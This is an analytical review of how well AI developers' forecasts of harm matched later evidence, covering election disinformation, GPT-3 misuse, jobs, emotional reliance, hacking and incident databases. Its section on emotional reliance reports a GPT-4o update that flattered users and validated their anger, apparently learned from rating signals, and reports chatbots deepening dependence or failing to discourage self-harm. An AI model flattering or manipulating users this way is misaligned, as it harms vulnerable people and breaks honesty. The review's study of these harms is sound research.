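Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cited a count of misinformation about the US election in which crude edits and other "cheap fakes" outnumbered AI-generated content by seven to one. This is good evidence that AI was not essential to the deceptions people noticed, but weaker evidence about AI's effect on the scale of deception. The 2023 report had warned about cheap mass production, and making 10,000 different fake videos without AI at $300 each would cost $3 million.

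The database also has gaps, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. They had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were partly judging their own prediction. Most of the famous cases involved images, audio or video, while OpenAI's 2019 warning and the 2023 report were mainly about text. A journalist can often show that a video is fake, but machine-written posts look like other posts, so a list of known cases will tend to miss them.

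In the best-known deception of 2024, a phone call used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Nobody repeated this on a similar scale. PolitiFact reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

According to Matishak's unnamed sources, a classified US assessment found no evidence that any foreign adversary successfully interfered in that year's presidential election, although Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. This counts against the more alarming forecasts, but intelligence agencies can detect tampering with voting systems much more easily than they can measure a small shift in opinion.

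Early evidence from the November 2026 midterms points the same way. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. One victory is weak evidence, since he might have won by more without the deepfakes. There is also less public information than in 2024, when US agencies issued public warnings about foreign campaigns, sometimes more than once a week. In September 2026, officials said they planned to release no such warnings before the vote.

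*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a harm that OpenAI's 2019 list left out: a chatbot may misinform a voter who asks an honest question. In an audit the paper cites, chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were generally about 92% to 95% accurate, but less accurate in Spanish. Only 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for election information. If each had asked one such question, roughly one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. That small share could still matter in a close race if the errors fell mainly on one group.

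### Did safeguards hold back the damage?

If the labs' precautions prevented a wave of disinformation, the warnings were self-defeating forecasts rather than false alarms. The precautions had some effect. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and other leading politicians in the month before the 2024 election. Some of those requests were surely jokes, and nobody knows how many users turned to another tool after ChatGPT refused.

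Other evidence suggests that the labs' safeguards had too many gaps to explain most of the shortfall. Since 2023 people have been able to download Meta's LLaMA, which is far more capable than GPT-2, and run it without any lab monitoring its use. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots in 2026. Ahmed reports that the chatbots disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. The institute was still finding flaws in October, weeks before the vote.

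Public defences were weaker too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reports that federal cooperation with states and industry had declined before the midterms. If safeguards had prevented a wave of AI-enabled election interference in 2024, some of it should have appeared in 2026, but so far nobody has shown that it did.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a better explanation: false stories mostly succeed with people who already want to believe them. Those people don't need a sophisticated fake, and others are hard to persuade with any fake. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) emphasizes legal and reputational risks. It found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because getting caught in a deception could bring legal penalties or damage their reputations.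 The consultant behind the Biden call did face legal penalties. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither attributes the outcome mainly to the labs' own safeguards.

OpenAI correctly predicted that propagandists would use language models. It is not yet clear whether this use changed many opinions or votes, though the evidence so far suggests that it did not. OpenAI never said how large the effect would be, so a small effect would refute the more dramatic forecasts others made but not OpenAI's.

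The political focus also drew attention away from the harm that non-consensual sexual images do to individuals. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that these images are a real danger of synthetic media, even if election deepfakes have done less damage than pessimists expected. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok later made such images in large numbers.

### Misuse of GPT-3

OpenAI could learn much more about how people misused its next model, GPT-3. It released the model in June 2020 through an interface that let approved developers send requests to it on OpenAI's own computers. For this staged release, OpenAI limited the number of users instead of the size of the model, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

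The paper that introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and fraudulent student essays among its possible misuses. It gave no probabilities, so readers could not tell which of these OpenAI thought most likely. The company prepared mainly for influence operations.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compared those expectations with almost two years of use. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

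OpenAI had listed spam in both 2019 and 2020 but misjudged how common it would be compared with propaganda. The racist role-play was closer to a complete miss. In 2019 OpenAI had warned of abusive posts on social media, but someone acting out a fantasy with a chatbot may never post the result.

OpenAI predicted that people would use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, as people in earlier influence operations had done by hand, so it capped the length of the model's answers. When it tried longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that it had misjudged the risk, and that short posts that amplified misleading content might be the greater danger.

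This evidence has limits. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases of each kind or the total number of users, so outsiders cannot calculate how common any abuse was. It could count only the misuse it detected, and state propagandists are probably better at hiding than people selling fake cures, so influence operations may have been more common than they looked. But OpenAI had first built its detection systems to catch the misuse it expected, which should have made political content easier to find than unexpected misuse. The unexpected misuse stood out anyway, which suggests that it was in fact more common.

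OpenAI was also assessing its own work, but it had little to gain by admitting that it had prepared for the wrong abuses. It failed to predict which kinds of misuse would be common, even though it had listed some of them.

### Jobs

In the same 2022 account, OpenAI wrote that its models might already be having significant effects on the labour market, but that it lacked a good understanding of the net effects. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, three of its researchers and Daniel Rock, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, published *GPTs are GPTs*. They estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of around 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%.

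These figures measure exposure, and the researchers called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needed to do it at the same quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged thousands of tasks from a government database of occupations. Writers, tax preparers and mathematicians were highly exposed, while people who mostly work with their hands were not.

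A job that is exposed to AI may still be safe. Suppose that half of a translator's working time goes on exposed tasks, and that AI halves the time these tasks take. The same work now takes 25% less time. The effect on employment then depends on demand, even though exposure is the same in every case. If customers want no more translation than before, a quarter of the jobs could go. If lower prices lead them to order a third more, employment stays the same, and if they order 50% more, it rises by about 12%.

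Employers also have to adopt the technology before it can affect anyone's job, and they may use it to improve quality instead of cutting staff. Eloundou and her co-authors said they were not predicting when firms would adopt language models, and their measure did not separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. Their figure of 19% of workers was therefore not a forecast of unemployment, though some people read it as one.

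The measure can still be tested as a ranking, by checking whether employment has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using US payroll records and the same exposure scores. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline.

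Other studies found little or no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that AI had caused no discernible disruption to the US labour market as a whole in the 33 months since ChatGPT's launch. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

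These results conflict less than they seem. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an exposed occupation, a 13% fall in their employment reduces total employment in the occupation by only about 1%. That would hurt new graduates but barely show up in national figures. The fall among young workers could also have causes other than AI. Technology companies, where many jobs are highly exposed, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to remove these effects by comparing workers within the same firm, which helps but doesn't rule out every alternative.

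Evidence from early 2026 left the question open. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed US workers since late 2022, but tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. They also found that people used AI for far fewer tasks than it could in theory speed up. This fits the argument that exposure shows where effects could occur, but their timing depends on adoption.

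It is therefore still unclear whether the harm of job loss has occurred, so *GPTs are GPTs* should not get credit for predicting it or blame for missing it. The paper's estimates were unusually precise, but they measured the opportunity for change rather than job loss. If the decline among young workers continues and spreads to older ones, the paper's ranking of occupations will look like a useful early warning.

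### Emotional reliance on chatbots

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, could hold a spoken conversation in a natural voice. In the system card, published that August, OpenAI reported that people in early tests had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the AI and need other people less, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It called for more research into the long-term effects.

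Here OpenAI named the harm and a mechanism, and had some observations to support the warning, but it did not estimate how many people would become attached or how soon. The card also came out about three months after the text version of the model and shortly after some subscribers had received the new voice feature. As with Snap's revised assessment of My AI, part of the public was already using the product.

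On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, praising bad ideas and validating anger and doubts. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In its account of the failure, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery.

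OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreement, so a model that learns from their ratings may learn to agree with them. The trial had the same weakness, since it measured whether users liked the model, and users tend to like flattery. The testers' vague unease predicted the problem better than either set of numbers. But nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, so this case doesn't show that labs should always trust testers over data.

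OpenAI also said it had learned to give more weight to people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Eight months before the flattering update, its system card had described early signs of users becoming attached to the model, but this warning seems to have had little influence on what the company tested.

In October 2025 OpenAI published the first figures on how common these problems were among ChatGPT users. It estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the groups contained roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively, with some overlap.

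The figure for attachment confirms that the predicted effect occurred. Many users also protested in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, some describing the loss of a friend. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The other two figures don't show that ChatGPT caused distress. In a US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so many people in crisis will write to any service with hundreds of millions of users.

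A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI gave slightly stronger evidence about cause. The researchers followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

The most serious claims are now in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had deepened his reliance on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three over delusions and psychological harm. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become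 less reliable in long conversations, the kind that attached users have.

OpenAI correctly predicted that users could become emotionally attached to the chatbot. The passage in the system card did not mention delusions or suicide, so if courts or later research find that the chatbot contributed to them, OpenAI will have foreseen the mechanism but not its worst consequences. As in the social media cases, lawsuits cannot show how often the chatbot contributes to such harms.

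### Hacking

Anthropic took the most drastic precaution of the five. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so much better at hacking than its predecessors. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic warned that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

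This forecast named the harm but described its size only as "severe" and its timing only as "soon". The claim about the model's abilities was much easier to test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but less clear evidence that the model was much better in practice at finding them.

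The difference matters because defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also need a working exploit, a way to use a flaw in an attack. If Mythos Preview had improved mainly at exploitation, a public release would have helped attackers more than defenders, which strengthens the case for restricting it. The model may then also have been less useful to Anthropic's partners than the announcement suggested.

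The seven-month lead over the trend gives some idea of how much time a restriction could gain. If progress had otherwise continued as before, models with the same ability would have appeared around November 2026 anyway. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use sooner, on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The full restriction on models of this class had lasted about two months, compared with nine for the largest GPT-2.

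Anthropic's staged release had a clearer purpose than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Organisations could use the delay to repair software, and a repaired flaw stays repaired when the next model comes out. During the nine months of GPT-2's release, people had few comparable repairs to make, although some built tools to detect its text.

In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state used an earlier model to attack about 30 organisations, with a few successes, and that the AI did most of the work. Some security specialists complained that the company published too little evidence for outsiders to check the account. If the account is right, hackers were already using AI in the way Anthropic feared, but it was unclear how much more harm they could do with a better model.

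Epoch AI examined what the model could do, not how much damage people did with it, so its review confirms part of Anthropic's reasoning but does not show how much harm the model caused. The dispute over harm may remain unsettled, because if attacks turn out to be rare, Anthropic can credit the repairs and safeguards, and its critics can say that it exaggerated the danger. Researchers could narrow the dispute by counting the repaired flaws and estimating how many of them attackers could have used.

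### Why the five cases give no accuracy rate

| Forecast | Harm named? | Size given? | Timing given? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, 2019 and 2023 | Yes | No | "Medium term", in 2023 only | Hit on use by propagandists; effect on voters undecided |
| Misuse of GPT-3, 2020 | Partly | No | No | Miss on which abuses would be common |
| Jobs, 2023 | Exposed tasks, not job losses | Yes, for exposure | No | Undecided |
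| Emotional reliance, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Hit on attachment; severe harm undecided |
| Hacking, 2026 | Yes | Only "severe" | Only "soon" | Ability partly confirmed; harm undecided |

Five prominent cases cannot yield an accuracy rate. Propaganda, spam and emotional attachment could count as three correct predictions if it is enough that a harm the labs named later appeared in some form. No prediction gave both a size and a date for the harm, so a standard that required both would leave nothing to score.

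Even with agreed scoring rules, five forecasts are too few to show how often labs predict harms correctly. Three hits out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the forecasts had been chosen at random. They are far from a random sample. People remember the GPT-2 announcement because it was controversial, and the warning about emotional reliance because of what followed. Labs' less famous warnings might have a better or worse record, and only a comparison of many predicted risks with many recorded incidents could begin to show which.

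## Lists of AI risks compared with recorded incidents

Some researchers have compared thousands of risks that developers, academics or companies wrote down with hundreds or thousands of incidents that journalists reported. These comparisons avoid relying on a few famous warnings, but they match kinds of harm instead of individual predictions. None of them follows a set of models from release to see which warnings came true.

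### What developers write down

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. A model card is a short document that describes a model and, ideally, its risks. Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks, and in about five out of six of those the developer had left the site's template in place. Many other developers had copied the section from another card. After the researchers removed the copies, 2,672 cards remained, about one in 170 of the original collection. These cards listed 2,863 distinct risks.

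Many of these risks are described as vaguely as the worst predictions in environmental impact statements. One model card lists "makes mistakes" and another lists "generates confusion". Other risks are specific enough to check, such as a model handling particular dialects badly.

Large developers publish longer reports, but these also often contain little about social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. Each report was scored from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (results detailed enough to interpret properly) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reports averaged 0.72, while later evaluations, mostly by outsiders, averaged 2.62. Part of this gap arises because the researchers found the later evaluations by searching for these subjects,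 so few of them could have scored zero.

Changes within companies over time are better evidence of neglect. Meta scored 3 for bias on its first two Llama models, in 2023, and 1 on Llama 4 in 2025. Across all developers, reporting on environmental impacts fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One company employee told the researchers that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that developers often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product or a regulator requires them. This account suggests that some companies leave out subjects they know how to measure. Interviewees said that good methods were lacking for other subjects, such as the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

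Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail the reports gave, not whether the reports were accurate. Their scoring also left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as lost jobs or declining trust, so it doesn't show how often developers try to predict those effects.

### Misuse in the lists and in the news

To compare the warnings with actual harms, Rao and colleagues used 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. They also used 967 risks that the MIT AI Risk Repository had gathered from 43 academic and industry frameworks. People had already sorted those risks. The language model GPT-4o extracted the risks from the model cards and sorted them and the incidents into seven categories. It sorted each item three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks listed by developers,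 the model agreed with human coders 84% of the time.

| Kind of harm | Share of developers' warnings | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
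| Overreliance and loss of human control | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents, and that developers and researchers both pay them too little attention. These two categories make up the largest share only when combined, at 35% of incidents. Discrimination and toxic content, a single category, accounts for 27%, and system failures account for 24%.

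The second claim is much stronger for developers than for researchers. Malicious use makes up 22% of incidents, compared with 17% of researchers' warnings and only 4% of developers'. The five-point gap between incidents and researchers' warnings may come partly from how the incidents were categorized. When the team tested GPT-4o on the MIT repository, it put 32 risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that people had categorized differently. If it treated the incidents the same way, it would have made both categories look more common in the news than in the researchers' lists. These differences aren't necessarily mistakes, since a deepfake used in a scam could reasonably go in either category.

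The developers and the journalists were also describing different systems. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face were language models, while the incidents included a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. A model card for a text generator could not be expected to predict the robot accident. The results also may not apply to the leading labs. OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, for example, was almost entirely about misuse.

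*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) compared more similar systems by including only incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two researchers read and coded all 499 incidents. They found malicious use in 198 (40%), far more than any other cause. The AI's false statements contributed to 56. Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't been using the AI, such as women whose faces appeared in fake pornography. In an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, most incidents harmed the user and few were malicious. Misuse therefore seems to have become more prominent with generative AI, and developers who learned from older incidents would have been badly prepared for it.

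Li and colleagues attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. Developers may also have failed to foresee some of the other 493. The coders worked from public reports, which rarely reveal what a developer expected, and they classed deepfake fraud as malicious use whether or not the developer foresaw it.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of children, found a similar pattern. The researchers coded 1,331 incidents and found that harm was associated more often with misuse, poor oversight and the setting in which people used the AI than with defects in the model. They call this finding provisional because the coders agreed only moderately on what had gone wrong.

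One case shows why testing a model may not reveal the harm. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The developer could have measured how often the system made such errors. But predicting that police would handcuff a student also required knowing that they would respond before anyone had checked the alarm.

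### What companies told investors

Most model cards are undated snapshots, so they can't be used to tell whether a warning came before the harm. Dated financial filings can, and companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must regularly use them to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three databases and looked for filings by the companies that had provided or used the AI. For 1,901 incidents, they had a company's filings from both before and after the incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples against human coding.

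In 44.8% of the cases, a company involved had disclosed the type of risk before the incident. In another 5.2%, a company disclosed it only afterwards, and in the other half, none ever did. The results differed greatly by type of harm. System failures include errors, false information and security flaws. Harms to society at large include disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power.

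| | Disclosed beforehand | Disclosed by the next filing | Beforehand, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents (1,901) | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| System failures (796) | 62% | 67% | 54% |
| Harms to society at large (169) | 1% | 2% | 29% |

The last column shows the results of a test of whether companies' warnings matched their own problems. The researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from a single year, then checked how many of the new types the company had disclosed. The overall figure hardly changes, because each company keeps the same set of types. For system failures, the true figure is only eight points higher than the shuffled one, so much of the 62% reflects which companies had the failures and how much they disclosed in general. For harms to society, the true figure is 28 points lower than the shuffled one.

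The filings are weak evidence that companies failed to foresee these harms. Companies write them to warn investors, and they cover the whole company instead of assessing a product before release. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. No filing by Alphabet, Google's parent company, had mentioned that type of harm. Even if staff had predicted the damage exactly, Alphabet would have had no reason to tell investors unless it threatened the company's finances. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly conclude that filings cover the risks companies face and omit many of the harms other people bear.

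The study also can't test the finding about misuse. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 with matching filings, mainly because the reports of many scams and deepfakes don't identify the company behind the tool. OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but it was left out because it didn't file with the regulator.

### Why a matching category is not a forecast

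Allmendinger and colleagues counted even vague warnings as matches. Microsoft's statement in a filing that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk when its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations. Tesla was more specific, warning that people would die in accidents involving its vehicles. When the researchers checked 94 matches, one coder judged that 46 of the warnings described the harm for the same kind of system, 43 were general, and five didn't describe it at all. If the share of specific warnings is typical of all the matches, companies gave a specific warning before only about 22% of the incidents, half the headline figure.

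The breadth of the categories matters as much as the wording. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of harms to society that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, even though the companies foresaw no more. Under the broader categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the news media, because both concern misinformation.

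Neither Rao and colleagues nor Allmendinger and colleagues counted false alarms, so a company could get a perfect score by listing all 24 risks every year. The share of incidents with a type of risk that the company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Part of this improvement may have come from companies listing more risks, since the share that disclosed any harm from AI rose from 13% to 57% over roughly the same period. When a company began to disclose a type of risk, another company had nearly always had an incident of that type in the past year, but the company itself usually had not. Learning from other companies' incidents is sensible, but it is much easier than foreseeing a new kind of harm.

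Rao and colleagues' comparison of shares has a different problem, because a harm's share of the warnings isn't an estimate of its probability. Suppose a model card mentions biased output nine times and fraud once, and half of the model's later incidents are frauds. Comparing 10% with 50% would suggest that the developer overlooked fraud, even though the card mentions it. The comparison can also make a developer look worse for adding accurate warnings. Ten more about bias would reduce fraud's share to 5%.

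Another weakness is that developers could have read about most of the incidents before they wrote their model cards. The cards date from July 2024, and although the incidents run to January 2025, the database includes cases from many years earlier. The gap in warnings about misuse is therefore partly a failure to pass on what was already known, which is arguably worse than a failure of foresight.

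### What reaches an incident database

All these studies treat recorded incidents as a measure of what went wrong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps a harm must pass through before it enters a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and keep a record. The record then has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

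A shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media will easily pass all these steps. A credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes may fail at the first, because a person who is refused a loan can't see who else was refused. Suppose deepfake scams and faulty credit scores each harm 1,000 people, and journalists report one in 20 of the scams but only one in 500 of the loan refusals. The database will then contain 50 scams and two refusals, and a developer who worried equally about both will seem to have worried too little about scams.

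Hoffmann (2025) also says in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database contains too many cases that grab attention or fit current debates. She thinks misuse of generative AI may be overrepresented for this reason. If so, the gap between developers' warnings and actual misuse is smaller than it looks. It probably doesn't disappear, since reporters would have to inflate misuse's share more than fivefold, from a true 4% to 22%.

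Slow harms are the most likely to be missing from incident records. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy use, students' overreliance on it, and companion chatbots that damage people's relationships, which don't usually happen as single events. Economic, social and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks researchers listed but 4% of recorded incidents. The difference could mean that researchers worry too much about these harms, or that the database can't record them. Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the researchers' concern forward-looking. They may be right, but the incident data can't show it. Other evidence, such as employment records, would be a better test.

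The method of collection also changes the count. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD. Volunteers and other contributors send cases to the AI Incident Database, and 123 named people had supplied most of the submissions. The OECD's monitor finds news stories automatically and groups those that appear within four days of each other, so it may count one event twice if another article appears a week later.

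Some entries don't describe a confirmed harm, because Li and colleagues assumed the worst when a report didn't say how things turned out. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

### More incidents, or more use?

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, in which recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It takes this as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. But recorded incidents would also rise if more people used AI or journalists paid it more attention, even if AI became no more dangerous.

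Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to separate these explanations in the case of driverless cars, for which unusually good data exist. California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report collisions, and its records show how many miles the cars drove, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. The AI Incident Database contained only 75 incidents involving driverless cars between July 2014 and February 2025, and none in more than half of the months. Reports also arrived an average of 170 days late, so a count of the last few months will be too low. The team concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the risk from such data, and that experts would have to interpret the results.

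Most AI products have no record of use comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked the main free programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bookmarks are a poor substitute because someone who bookmarks a program may never open it or may make thousands of fakes with it.

Mengesha and colleagues attempted a similar adjustment for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose, but the share that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%.

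The choice of what to count can reverse the result. The team also found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were about particular people; the others were safety tests or general accounts of the problem.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change after allowing for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matching database entries | 2 | 12 | Doubled |
| Entries about particular people | 2 | 6 | None |
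| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | Fell by 44% |

Dividing harms by use is therefore not enough if the count of harms is unreliable. The estimate in the last row is the best of the three, because a handful of news stories is weak evidence about millions of private conversations. But it relies heavily on OpenAI's figures for how many of its users have such conversations and how often its models respond well, which the researchers applied to all chatbots. They assumed that chatbots responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, so all of the estimated improvement comes from the last five months of that year, when OpenAI's own tests showed its newer models doing better. Those tests used especially difficult conversations, which probably makes the totals too high.

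After allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues gave a weight of 59% to the conclusion that use had risen while the harm per conversation had not. They gave 10% to the conclusion that the risk per conversation was growing, and 32% to the possibility that the data couldn't settle the question.

News coverage could also bias the trend downward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, suggests that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Recorded incidents per user could then fall even if the products were no safer.

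The adjustment works worst for deliberate harm, the category developers most neglect in their lists. Criminals don't report how often they try to deceive people with AI, and many failed attempts leave no record. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they couldn't tell whether the risk was rising or falling.

A forecast should therefore specify whether it means total harm or harm per use. By these estimates, a 2024 prediction that more conversations about self-harm would go badly the following year would have been right, but a prediction that each conversation would become more dangerous would have been wrong. A warning that chatbots "may encourage self-harm" would fit either result.

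## Ways to make forecasts before release more accurate and testable

Researchers have built software that helps developers think of possible harms. It might reduce the number of harms that developers miss entirely, but nobody has shown that it predicts later harm. Researchers have also run tournaments in which people attach probabilities and dates to future events. These methods could make forecasts precise enough to score, but the tournaments have so far scored mainly forecasts about AI's capabilities and very few about its effects on people.

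### Tools that suggest possible harms

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that pairs each group of people an AI system might affect with each of the system's possible errors, then writes the start of a story for each pair. In a story about hiring software, the reader imagines being a qualified applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected. The researchers asked 98 online workers and GPT-3 to complete such stories for five hypothetical systems, and collected 4,113 harms. The workers and the model produced similar numbers of distinct harms but different types, so together they identified more types than either did alone.

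The study tested whether the harms made sense and how varied they were. It could not test whether the predictions were accurate, because the systems were hypothetical. Nine professionals who reviewed the results said they found harms they would not have thought of, but some warned that the tool replaces the work of imagining harms with the work of reviewing them. The lists averaged more than 800 harms per system, so a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about 27 hours.

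*Farsight* (2024) reports a more controlled experiment. Its software appears beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of similar past incidents, along with possible uses and harms generated by another language model. The researchers randomly assigned 42 Google employees to the full tool, a simpler version or a written guide based on existing methods. Participants first listed the harms of an email summariser unaided, then used their assigned tool or guide on a different product, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again unaided.

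Participants named an average of 2.4 more harms after using the full tool than before, and 3.0 more after using the simpler version. The written guide made almost no difference. The extra harms were not rated as more likely or more severe than the earlier ones, but the seven raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a change in quality, so the experiment shows that the tool gave people more ideas, but not whether those ideas were good.

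*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents software that matches a new product with past incidents that might hold lessons for it. The researchers trained it on data up to October 2024, then tested it on a "future holdout" of 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o judged the software's top match more relevant than that of a simpler text-matching method for 85% of the products. But GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train the software, and the test didn't measure prediction, because nobody checked whether the products went on to cause similar harms. The researchers also asked 21 people to rate their own plans for assessing risk before and after using the tool. The ratings rose, but there was no control group, and people may prefer a second draft even without the tool.

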